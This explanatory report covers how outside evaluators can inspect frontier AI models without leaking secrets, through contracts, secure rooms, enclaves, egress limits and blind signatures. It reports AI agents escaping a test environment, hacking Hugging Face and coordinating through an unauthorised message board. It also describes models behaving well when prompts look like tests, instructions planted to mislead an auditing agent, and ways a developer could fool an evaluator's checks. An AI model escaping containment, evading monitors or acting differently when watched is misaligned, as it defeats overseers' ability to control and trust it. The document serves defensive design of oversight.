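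- Model manipulation: an attacker alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an attacker gets round the model's safeguards.
- Accidental exposure: somebody reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's passwords or access keys.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and an attacker exploits it.

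They treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to cause real harm, as a possible result of the others.

Some of these have already happened. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model, to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. METR (2026), an AI evaluator, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and spent a large amount of its credit on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint (an address where software accepts requests) that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

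Hurel and colleagues also rated how much each type of access contributes to each danger. They judged the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest overall, and the ability to send queries or see evaluation results among the least risky. More surprisingly, they rated access to training data and methods as a high risk for capability reconstruction, but reading the model's internals as only a medium one. A description of how a developer trained a model may help a rival more than a week spent studying its activations. A designer who guards the weights closely but lets evaluators take documents home may therefore leave the greater reconstruction risk in place.

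These ratings reflect the judgement of experts who met in three workshops, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Google supported the project, and the study focuses mostly on harm that starts with a leak from the developer. None of the seven categories covers leaks of test questions to the company under test, so an evaluator that adopts the list should add that as an eighth. The study also leaves out access by government regulators.

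### What regulators can demand

The European Union gives its regulators the strongest formal rights. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are society-wide dangers.

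For such an evaluation the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article does not explicitly mention weights, so a developer could dispute how deep the access must go. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting in August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, so a designer should check the current text before relying on any of these provisions.

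Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. The code mainly affects the evaluator's column of the table. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories promise independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including access to internal components and to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define exactly what is sufficient. It is more specific about a developer's own testers, whose access, according to Apollo Research, should include activations and gradients as appropriate. Apollo wants the Commission to issue guidelines giving outside evaluators equivalent access.

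American regulators have weaker rights. Federal testing before release is voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, but it gives officials no general right to inspect a model. The law lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and must keep the full version for five years. An evaluator could copy this rule into its contracts.

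The American government may have more power as a customer. Apollo Research suggests that, under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the government could require standard evaluations when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. A developer that wanted the contract would then have to give evaluators access.

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

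Outside the EU, then, a designer can't assume that a regulator can force a developer to fill in the regulator's column. The developer has to agree to it in advance, preferably before the evaluator starts work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent case shows what happens when nobody has settled who may learn what. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it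 free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In the table's terms, this evaluation was mostly about training methods and other information from outside the box, and much less about the weights. Yet the secrets were valuable enough that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important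 evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this table was difficult to write, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

An AI evaluator faces a problem that a Privacy CA never did, because the evidence for its finding can be the secret itself. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company is advancing quickly because AI agents have found a way to halve the cost of training. The most convincing proof would be a description of the method, which is what a rival would want.

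Readers can check some of METR's reasoning. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Outsiders can see from these numbers that the size of the acceleration is uncertain, but they can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

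The interpretation matters because METR and Anthropic did not fully agree. In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. To find out which of them is right, a verifier needs evidence that only METR and Anthropic have.

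Broad redaction rights do not always lead to heavy redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. However, the review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Redaction is likely to become a bigger problem as evaluators get deeper access, because they will have more confidential information to write about.

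The question of what a regulator may learn arose after publication. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee for business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide it or the missing information, and accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason to withhold material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

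Byrne's distinction is sound, so the table gives regulators and the public separate columns. Anthropic could reasonably answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that other parliaments would soon ask for the same thing. Politicians may also struggle to judge technical evidence that even METR and Anthropic found ambiguous. A second evaluator might serve them better by reading the full report under the same security rules as METR, then telling the committee whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. The contract for an evaluation should name that evaluator, or the official who may appoint one, before the work begins.

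## Letting evaluators inspect a model without taking it away

Once the parties have agreed who may learn what, the evaluator needs a way to learn what it is allowed to without taking anything else. The Privacy CA didn't have this problem because it saw only the public half of the endorsement key, which is useless to a thief. An AI evaluator has four broad options, and the table starts with the one that relies most on the evaluator's good conduct.

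| Arrangement | What protects the model | Main costs | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement and a small cleared team | The evaluator's honesty and its own security | Vetting, and fewer people who can do the work | Often only when the material turns up somewhere else |
| Secure room on the developer's site | Company computers that stay in the building | Staff time on both sides; the developer can watch the tests | Computer and door logs may reveal copied files, but not what people remember |
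| Restricted interface to the internals | The developer's servers, which return only certain measurements | Engineering work; the developer sees the questions | Odd patterns of queries; the evaluator may never notice a swapped model |
| Enclave that runs an agreed test and releases only the result | Hardware, and code that both sides have approved | Code review, legal work and slower runs | A changed hash if someone alters the software; a flaw in approved code may leave no trace |

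The case for the arrangements lower in the table is that people can check programs more thoroughly than they can check each other. An article in Lawfare pointed out that all parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose, but nobody can guarantee the same of a human inspector. Most of the deepest evaluations still use the first two arrangements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

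### Contracts, cleared teams and secure rooms

A confidentiality agreement is cheap and lets evaluators work mostly as they like. Hurel and colleagues suggest terms including a ban on logging answers in the way distillation requires, destruction of data after the work, notice of any breach and a fixed end date. They would combine these with staff security screening and login credentials that expire automatically.

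Such an agreement lets the developer sue over a leak, but it doesn't prevent leaks or reliably reveal them. After LLaMA's weights appeared on BitTorrent, no contract could get them back. That leak was obvious, but others can be hard to detect. If an evaluator's employee described a training method to a friend at a rival company, the developer might notice the rival improving a few months later but would struggle to tell a leak from an independent discovery.

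A secure room prevents the simplest kind of theft, since the evaluators use the developer's computers and leave them there. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classed on-site evaluation as preferred but not yet feasible. But by October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. This arrangement is much looser than a locked room with one terminal, which would protect more secrets but let the evaluators learn less.

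Working on the developer's premises also lets the developer set the limits of an inquiry. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the investigators could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

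OpenAI had a right to redact but used it sparingly. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. The restrictions on what the team could ask and run probably mattered more. Readers can allow for such restrictions only if they know about them. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks evaluators to be open about the nature of their access and the terms of the work.

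Neither arrangement does much to protect the evaluator's own secrets. An evaluator who types test questions into a company laptop has to assume the company can read them.

### A restricted interface

With a restricted interface, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets evaluators request particular measurements. An evaluator might send 1,000 prompts and ask for the activations at one layer of the model. Evaluators can work from anywhere, and the developer can log each request. Hurel and colleagues recommend tailoring the interface to the agreed task and reviewing the pattern of queries, because outsiders can learn a lot about a model through an interface. They cite a study in which researchers stole part of a production language model.

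Developers and evaluators often argue about how much such an interface should offer. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure it. They trained small neural networks, or probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results depended on the task:

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. The researchers tested this on 1,650 small models that they had trained themselves.
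- To detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, the probes needed to see one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). Further layers added little.
- To detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, access to hidden layers was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. This test used 1,500 small models.

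If a developer refuses to open more layers, an evaluator could use these results to ask for more queries or computing power instead. But the results don't show that one layer is enough for a real investigation. The lie-detecting probes had at most 30,000 parameters and were trained on examples already labelled as lies or honest answers. Extra access did not always help them detect kinds of lies that were missing from their training data. Goyal and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same access.

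The third result also points to the interface's main weakness, which is that the evaluator can't see the server and has to trust the developer's claim that the answers came from the right model. A dishonest developer could connect a safer version for the week of the test. Access to early layers makes crude substitutions easier to catch, but the developer also supplies those measurements and could fake them with more effort. An enclave addresses this problem more directly, through attestation.

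### The 2024 rehearsal

The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that lets organisations run programs on each other's data without seeing it. In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or refuse every computation, and that the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave.

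The trial put no secrets at risk, however, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test used five rows from a public set of biology questions. The trial showed that the procedure worked and which security features were still missing, but it could not show that a company would trust an enclave with a model it wanted to keep secret.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's private models with questions that Google could not see. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) gave the technical details in *Double Blind Evals*.

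Trask and colleagues wanted to stop test questions from leaking into training data. They cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator can't check that the developer has kept them. Taking a copy of the weights would solve the problem, but Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model for this purpose.

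The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google released in 2025. Two evaluators tested it:

- AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
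- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud service, in an enclave that combined an Intel processor with a single Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. The procedure had seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
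2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch it off but gains no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code and its secret material, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
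7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted it.

The blacked-out code is hard to approve. Google would not want AVERI to read all the code that runs Gemini, but a hidden program might copy AVERI's questions and send them to Google. Trask and colleagues observed that any program is built from elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not secret. Their solution is to have software check that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the code without learning how the developer combined the operations.

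The general design sends only overall scores to the evaluator, but in the AILuminate test AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical account doesn't include Gemini's results.

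### What the pilot left open

Google could not fully meet the standard for hidden code. Trask and colleagues admit that running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the enclave included some of Google's own code. AVERI knowingly accepted this, although it could neither inspect that code nor check it against the list. If the code had leaked the questions, AVERI's best clue might have been a later Gemini model doing suspiciously better on the reserve questions than on fresh ones of the same kind.

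The enclave's operating system had a subtler gap, because evaluators had to trust that the expected hashes Google published came from the source code it published. A hash is useful only to someone who knows what the original software contained. Ideally, anyone could build the software from its public source code, hash the result and compare it with the enclave's hash. Outsiders had validated Google's build process, but each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy.

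They also had to trust the hardware, although researchers have successfully attacked other enclaves. And they had to accept Google as the developer, the cloud provider and the party that checked the attestation.

The pilot ran prompts and did not examine the model's internals. Nobody read activations, calculated gradients or retrained the model. AVERI could have obtained the same kind of evidence through Google's ordinary interface, but that would have revealed its questions. A double-blind test of this kind therefore helps protect a benchmark, but it would not expose a model that behaves well because the prompts look like a test.

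Larger models will also be harder to handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, whereas a model with trillions of parameters needs many chips with encrypted connections between them. With Gemini, legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. Computing power was a smaller obstacle, since Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia's figures. An evaluator who starts planning only when the model is ready will probably not finish before its release.

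### An enclave that reaches the internals

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a deeper enclave evaluation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two components around the model inside the enclave. One is a standard set of tools for measuring and altering what happens in the model, and the other is a governed exit that inspects and limits everything that leaves.

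McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list what the tools would let an evaluator do:

- capture activations as the model processes a prompt
- steer the model, which means adding a pattern to its activations or removing one to see how its behaviour changes
- observe which of the model's "experts" (sections that it uses only for some inputs) handle each piece of text
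- calculate gradients with respect to the input, which show which parts of a prompt most affect the answer

With steering, for example, an outsider could repeat Anthropic's experiment of suppressing a model's suspicion of a test, without holding the weights.

According to the ICML paper, enclaves were ready for production use, but the tools still had to be built and validated. A technical brief from Pour Demain describes a test of part of the idea with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that copies out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report the brief's measurements. They give an overhead of 33 to 38% for running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. However, their detailed results show 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38% appears to come from another model.

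This figure compares runs inside and outside an enclave, both with the measuring tool attached. Without the tool, the enclave added only 6.7% for GLM-5.1, which is within the 5 to 7% range given in OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). Both figures are right, but anyone who wants to inspect activations should plan for the higher one.

The measuring tool slows a run much more than the enclave does. On what seems to be the other model, an ordinary run outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Attaching the tool raised this to 1.567 seconds, about three and a half times as long, and moving everything into an enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds.

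The tool slows the model down because it has to run a little of its own code at each layer. A graphics chip gets its instructions from the computer's main processor, and it needs hundreds of them to produce one piece of text. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. A replay would skip the tool's code, so the main processor has to send the instructions one at a time. In an enclave, each instruction also takes slightly longer to send because the link between the two processors is encrypted. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could recover some of the lost speed by slowing down only the layers under study.

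An evaluator can tolerate overheads like these. A test that would take two days without the tool or the enclave might take ten, and the computing bill would rise in proportion. It is less clear whether a developer would trust the exit controls. Testing with GLM-5.1 could not settle that, because the model's weights are public. In November 2026, OpenMined and Pour Demain presented a proposal for a European pilot, which could provide better evidence if a company supplies a model it wants to protect.

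### How much can leave

An egress limit caps or filters the information that may leave the place where an evaluator inspects a model. A simple calculation shows why a cap protects the weights well.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits. The weights then occupy 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Suppose also that the enclave can release reports of up to one megabyte, which is 8 × 10⁶ bits. To smuggle out all the weights, a thief would need

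(8 × 10¹²) ÷ (8 × 10⁶) = 10⁶

or a million reports. At ten reports a day, that would take about 270 years.

The cap has to cover the total as well as each report. An automated test that released 1,000 reports a day would release a million in less than three years, which could be enough to leak all the original weights. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could compress the weights to 4 bits each and would need only half as many reports. A limit of 1,000 reports for the whole evaluation would be safer, because it would leak at most a thousandth of the original weights however fast the evaluator worked.

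But a cap of this size does not protect the architecture. A few kilobytes can describe how many layers a model has, how wide they are and how they connect, so a one-megabyte report could contain that description a couple of hundred times over. The key idea behind a new training method might fit in a paragraph. The documents about training that worried Hurel and colleagues are the kind of material that a size limit doesn't stop.

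Activations create the opposite problem, since they are too large to release. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token, each number takes 2 bytes and the model has 100 layers, the activations for one token come to

16,384 × 2 × 100 = 3,276,800 bytes

or about 3.3 megabytes. The data for a single token would not fit in a report, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens would produce 3.3 gigabytes. The evaluator's analysis therefore has to run inside the enclave, with only summaries coming out. If a probe gives each token a score of 2 bytes, for instance, one report can hold the scores for 500,000 tokens.

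Summaries can reveal the architecture too. A list of 16,384 activations from one layer reveals that layer's width, and statistics on the model's experts may reveal how many it has. The filter should therefore check the form of a report as well as its size. The parties could agree in advance on a table with fixed columns, such as the test's name, the number of prompts and the failure rate. Fixed columns would also protect the evaluator, because a developer that reviewed each report before release could hold back a bad result and claim to be guarding a secret.

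### Releasing a single bit

An open-source prototype called "auditor in a box" takes the egress limit to its extreme. It runs a language model inside an enclave as a go-between for two parties who don't trust each other. The parties first write a plan that lists the inputs, the steps of the analysis and the outputs. Each step can be code or a prompt for the model. Both parties sign the plan and send encrypted data to the enclave, which does only what the plan allows.

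For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a developer trains its models on their own chains of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. The developer would submit its training records, and the language model would search them and output yes or no, which is one bit. A weekly check would release at most 52 bits a year, about enough to spell a six-letter word, no matter what went wrong inside.

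Even one bit can be useful to a rival. A corrupted language model could raise a false alarm only when the developer was using a certain new technique, and an accomplice who saw the alarm would learn that the developer was using it. The prototype uses a model with public weights so that both sides can examine it. But a dishonest developer can also download the model and try different wordings until it finds one it can hide in its records to make the model answer "no". Requiring a majority vote among several models would make both tricks harder.

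The model may also flag the developer by mistake. If so, the prototype lets the developer submit further evidence, which the enclave assesses under rules that both sides have signed. A public log records each appeal and whether it succeeded. An honest developer should need few attempts, so a string of rejections may indicate that a developer kept rewording its evidence until it passed.

The prototype runs sample plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but it is still basic. It suits narrow factual questions better than judgements such as whether a model schemes, for which there is no agreed procedure that would produce a trustworthy yes or no. An enclave can at least attach proof to any answer it produces, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed benchmark results that users can check.

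### Investigations that nobody can plan

All these enclave designs require the parties to agree on a program, or at least a set of tools, before the work starts. The main objection is that investigators often don't know what they are looking for. At OpenAI, for example, METR's team examined agents that had coordinated their attack through an unauthorised message board. Before the incident, an evaluator would have had little reason to write a program to search for such a board.

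The problem may also lie outside the model that goes into the enclave. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, including whether it monitors every place it uses a model and how it responds to a warning. An investigator can learn about these by talking to staff and following up on odd answers, but not by inspecting the weights in an enclave.

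Supporters of automated checks reply that people should explore first and automate afterwards. An evaluator would spend time inside the company with broad access, find out which questions matter and where the relevant data is, and then turn each question into a signed plan. The enclave would run these plans every week while the evaluator was away. The evaluator would return occasionally to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions.

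This works well for anything that needs repeated checks. Embedding a team for every version of a model would be expensive and expose the company's secrets each time. The visits are still needed because an enclave can prove that it searched the records it received and found nothing, but not that the developer handed over all its records. Somebody who knows the company's systems has to check for training runs whose records never reach the enclave.

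Automation helps less on the first visit, when the evaluators see the most and the developer knows least about what they will find. For that visit, the developer still depends on contracts, cleared staff and its own premises. Automation reduces how many people need broad access and for how long, but someone must have that access before the work can be automated.

Another possible reply is to put an investigator inside the enclave. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI agent examines private material there and answers a verifier's questions about it. The agent can choose where to look, so the parties don't have to specify every step beforehand. But in the version tested, the agent relied on outside AI services, so both sides have to trust another company. The material might also contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. The paper suggests the verifier could ask the agent whether it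 sees evidence of such an attack, but an agent that has already been fooled may well answer no.

Pour Demain's standard tools could be a less ambitious way to make exploration easier. In the double-blind pilot, each new program needed the developer's approval, so an evaluator with a new idea might have had to wait days to try it. If the developer approved a set of operations once, evaluators could combine them freely and look at the summaries before deciding what to try next. They still couldn't pursue questions that the tools didn't cover, and the total egress limit would have to allow for many false starts. The contract for a first evaluation of an unfamiliar developer should therefore give evaluators time on site before anyone writes the automated tests, and let them return whenever a result doesn't make sense.

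## Using blind signatures: what they hide and what they cannot

Secure rooms and enclaves limit what an evaluator can take away. Blind signatures address a different problem, the Privacy CA's ability to tell a website whose computer it was dealing with. In a blind signature, the signer signs a message without being able to see it or recognise it later.

Chaum (1983) proposed blind signatures for electronic money in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*. A customer makes up a serial number for a coin, hides it and asks a bank to sign the hidden number. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and signs. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank can check its signature and confirm that nobody has spent that serial number before, but it can't tell which customer withdrew the coin.

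### The arithmetic

The blog post *blind signatures* (2007) compares the method to signing through carbon paper. A customer seals a sheet of paper and a piece of carbon paper in an envelope, and the signer signs the outside. The signature goes through to the sheet, which the signer never sees.

In RSA, the signer again has a public key, n and e, and a private key, d. To get a signature on a message m:

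1. The customer picks a random number r, computes m·rᵉ mod n and sends the result to the signer.
2. The signer raises that number to the power d, as for any RSA signature, and returns the answer.
3. The customer divides the answer by r.

Raising rᵉ to the power d gives back r, so the signer's answer is mᵈ·r mod n. Dividing by r leaves mᵈ mod n, which is the ordinary signature on m. (Dividing by r here means multiplying by the number that, multiplied by r, leaves a remainder of 1.)

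For example, suppose n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. The customer wants a signature on the message 8 and picks r = 7. The customer computes 8 × 7³ = 2744, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 55, and sends 49 to the signer. The signer computes 49²⁷ mod 55 and returns the result, 14. The customer divides 14 by 7 to get the signature, 2. Anyone can check this signature with the public key, because 2³ is 8, which is the message.

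The signer can't work out the message from 49. If the customer had chosen the message 2 and r = 13, the blinded message would also have been 49, and the customer would have converted the signer's reply of 14 into 18, the correct signature on 2. With real keys, practically every possible message has an r that would produce the same blinded message. For the same reason, a signer who later sees the message 8 and its signature can't tell which customer it came from, even with unlimited computing power.

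Anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11 and work out d from that, so real keys use an n large enough that factoring it should be impractical.

This bare version also lets anyone with two signatures multiply them to forge a third. Multiplying the signatures 2 and 18 gives 36, which is a valid signature on 16, the product of the two messages, although the signer never signed 16. Real systems avoid this by signing a padded hash of the message. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a version whose finished signatures are standard RSA-PSS signatures, so verifiers need no special software. *The One-More-RSA-Inversion Problems and the Security of Chaum's Blind Signature Scheme* (Bellare, Namprempre and colleagues, 2001) proves Chaum's scheme secure under an assumption about how hard RSA is to invert. Security here means that a customer who obtains ten blind signatures can't turn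 them into eleven. It is defined by the number of signatures because the signer doesn't know which messages it has signed.

### Blinding the Privacy CA

The mailing-list thread *Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA* opens with an anonymous analysis from August 2002 of what blind signatures could do for trusted computing. The computer would still show the Privacy CA its endorsement key certificate to prove that it had a genuine chip, but it would blind its new attestation identity key before sending it. The Privacy CA would sign the blinded key, and the computer would remove the blinding and use the resulting certificate as before.

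The Privacy CA could then no longer unmask users, because its records would contain only blinded keys. A website that obtained those records couldn't match them to the keys it had seen. The other faults would remain, and one would get worse:

- **False identities.** The Privacy CA, or anyone who stole its key, could still certify keys that had never been inside a chip.
- **Availability.** The Privacy CA would still have to be online to issue new certificates.
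- **Secretly extracted keys.** In the original design, a website with good evidence of cheating could ask the Privacy CA which chip was responsible. After blinding, nobody could answer.

If somebody published a key extracted from a chip, the Privacy CA could still refuse that chip new certificates. But certificates issued before the discovery would keep working, so the anonymous contributor suggested making them valid for only a limited time.

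Blinding also leaves a separate Privacy CA with little to do. It no longer knows the link it was meant to keep secret, so the contributor argued that it might as well merge with the body that certifies the chips. Outsiders would then know whom to hold responsible for a forgery. Adam Back, another contributor, later objected in *Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA* that computers would still depend on an otherwise unnecessary online third party.

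Blinding also rules out a check in the fifth step of the original protocol, where the chip unlocks a certificate only after confirming that the key in it is its own. A Privacy CA that can't see the key can't have the chip check it, so an owner with one genuine chip could use it to get a certificate for a blinded key made in ordinary software. To prevent this, the chip would have to do the blinding itself or prove that the hidden key was one of its own.

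Back (2002), in *Re: Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA*, looked for ways to limit a Privacy CA's power to forge credentials. The CA might be able only to exchange existing credentials for new ones, or it might automatically expose its private key if it created a credential from nothing. Back suggested both ideas but did not work out how to build them.

Back was more relaxed about secretly extracted keys and wanted to "define away" the problem. Owners control their hardware, and perhaps 1 to 5% of them would break it, as some PlayStation owners did with modified chips. That attitude is sensible when each cheat does little harm, but it would be a poor basis for certifying AI models, because a single dangerous model with a false certificate could do a lot of damage.

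The anonymous contributor also considered two alternatives to Chaum's method. One was a credential scheme by the cryptographer Stefan Brands, in which the hidden part of a certificate could contain information about the endorsement key. An owner could then prove that the chip was not on a list of revoked chips, but a cheat would decline to do so. The other was group signatures, in which a chip signs as an anonymous member of a group and a designated party can identify the signer if necessary. That party can't forge identities, so it is less dangerous than the Privacy CA. The contributor thought group signatures offered good privacy but were still cutting-edge and generally less efficient. DAA, the scheme the industry adopted as an alternative to the Privacy CA, drew on group signatures but left out the power to identify signers.

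The blinded Privacy CA shows that a key somebody has published can be revoked without letting anyone link an identity key to an endorsement key. Revoking a key that a cheat keeps secret does require that someone can make this link. AARG!Anonymous had suggested the day before that all revocation requires it, which is true only in the second case. Someone designing an evaluation body should therefore decide who may trace a bad certificate before deciding to hide anything.

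### Camenisch's one-time certificates

In 2004, Camenisch proposed a way to keep one of the Privacy CA's most useful checks, counting each chip's requests, without creating a trail. A chip would first use DAA to show the Privacy CA that it was genuine, using the same pseudonym each time. The Privacy CA would count the requests under that pseudonym and, if there weren't too many, issue an anonymous certificate that the chip could use once, at a website.

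These certificates need three properties:

- Nobody can link a certificate's issue to its use.
- A chip can use each certificate only once and with only one verifier, which Camenisch achieved by including the verifier's name and something like a serial number.
- A chip can't pass its certificate to another. The certificate and the chip's DAA credential contain the same hidden value, and the chip has to prove that they match.

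Blind signatures are one way to get unlinkability. Camenisch instead used the technique behind DAA, in which the chip proves it has a valid certificate without showing it.

With this design, the website could run the Privacy CA itself without loss of privacy or security, so the two would gain nothing by colluding. Camenisch also made the scheme work without changing the chip. Like the original Privacy CA, it would catch a widely shared key but not a lone cheat who stayed below the limit.

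Separating the check from the use is the idea that carries over best. The issuer learns something about the chip during the check, but nobody can connect that to what the chip does later.

### An evaluator has to see before signing

The bank can sign a coin without seeing its serial number because the coin's value doesn't depend on that number. The bank only has to know that the customer has paid. Similarly, the Privacy CA has to know that the chip is genuine, but not which new key the chip has generated.

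An evaluator's signature is useful only because it certifies something about a particular model. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator a blinded statement that the model with a certain hash passed a test for hacking ability. The evaluator could sign the statement but couldn't read it, so the hash might belong to a model that failed the test or one the evaluator had never tested.

Blinding can't protect model internals during an inspection, because it hides a message from the signer, and here the signer is the evaluator, the one outsider who has to see those internals. Protecting them during the inspection still requires contracts, restricted interfaces or enclaves.

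Blinding can protect the next step, when somebody presents the certificate:

1. The evaluator tests the model, knowing which model it is and who developed it.
2. If the model passes, the developer creates a new pair of keys and blinds a hash of the public key.
3. The evaluator signs the blinded hash, using a signing key that it reserves for models that have passed this test.
4. The developer removes the blinding. It can later show the signature to a verifier and prove that it has the matching private key.

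The verifier learns that the holder had a model that passed, but not which model or whose. The evaluator wouldn't recognise the certificate either.

However, these steps don't tie the certificate to the model, so a developer could present a good model's certificate while running a bad one. Camenisch prevented this kind of transfer with a secret inside the chip, but a model's owner can read any secret stored in its weights. Software in an enclave could instead create the key pair and use the private key only while running the model with the tested hash.

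### Who would want an anonymous certificate

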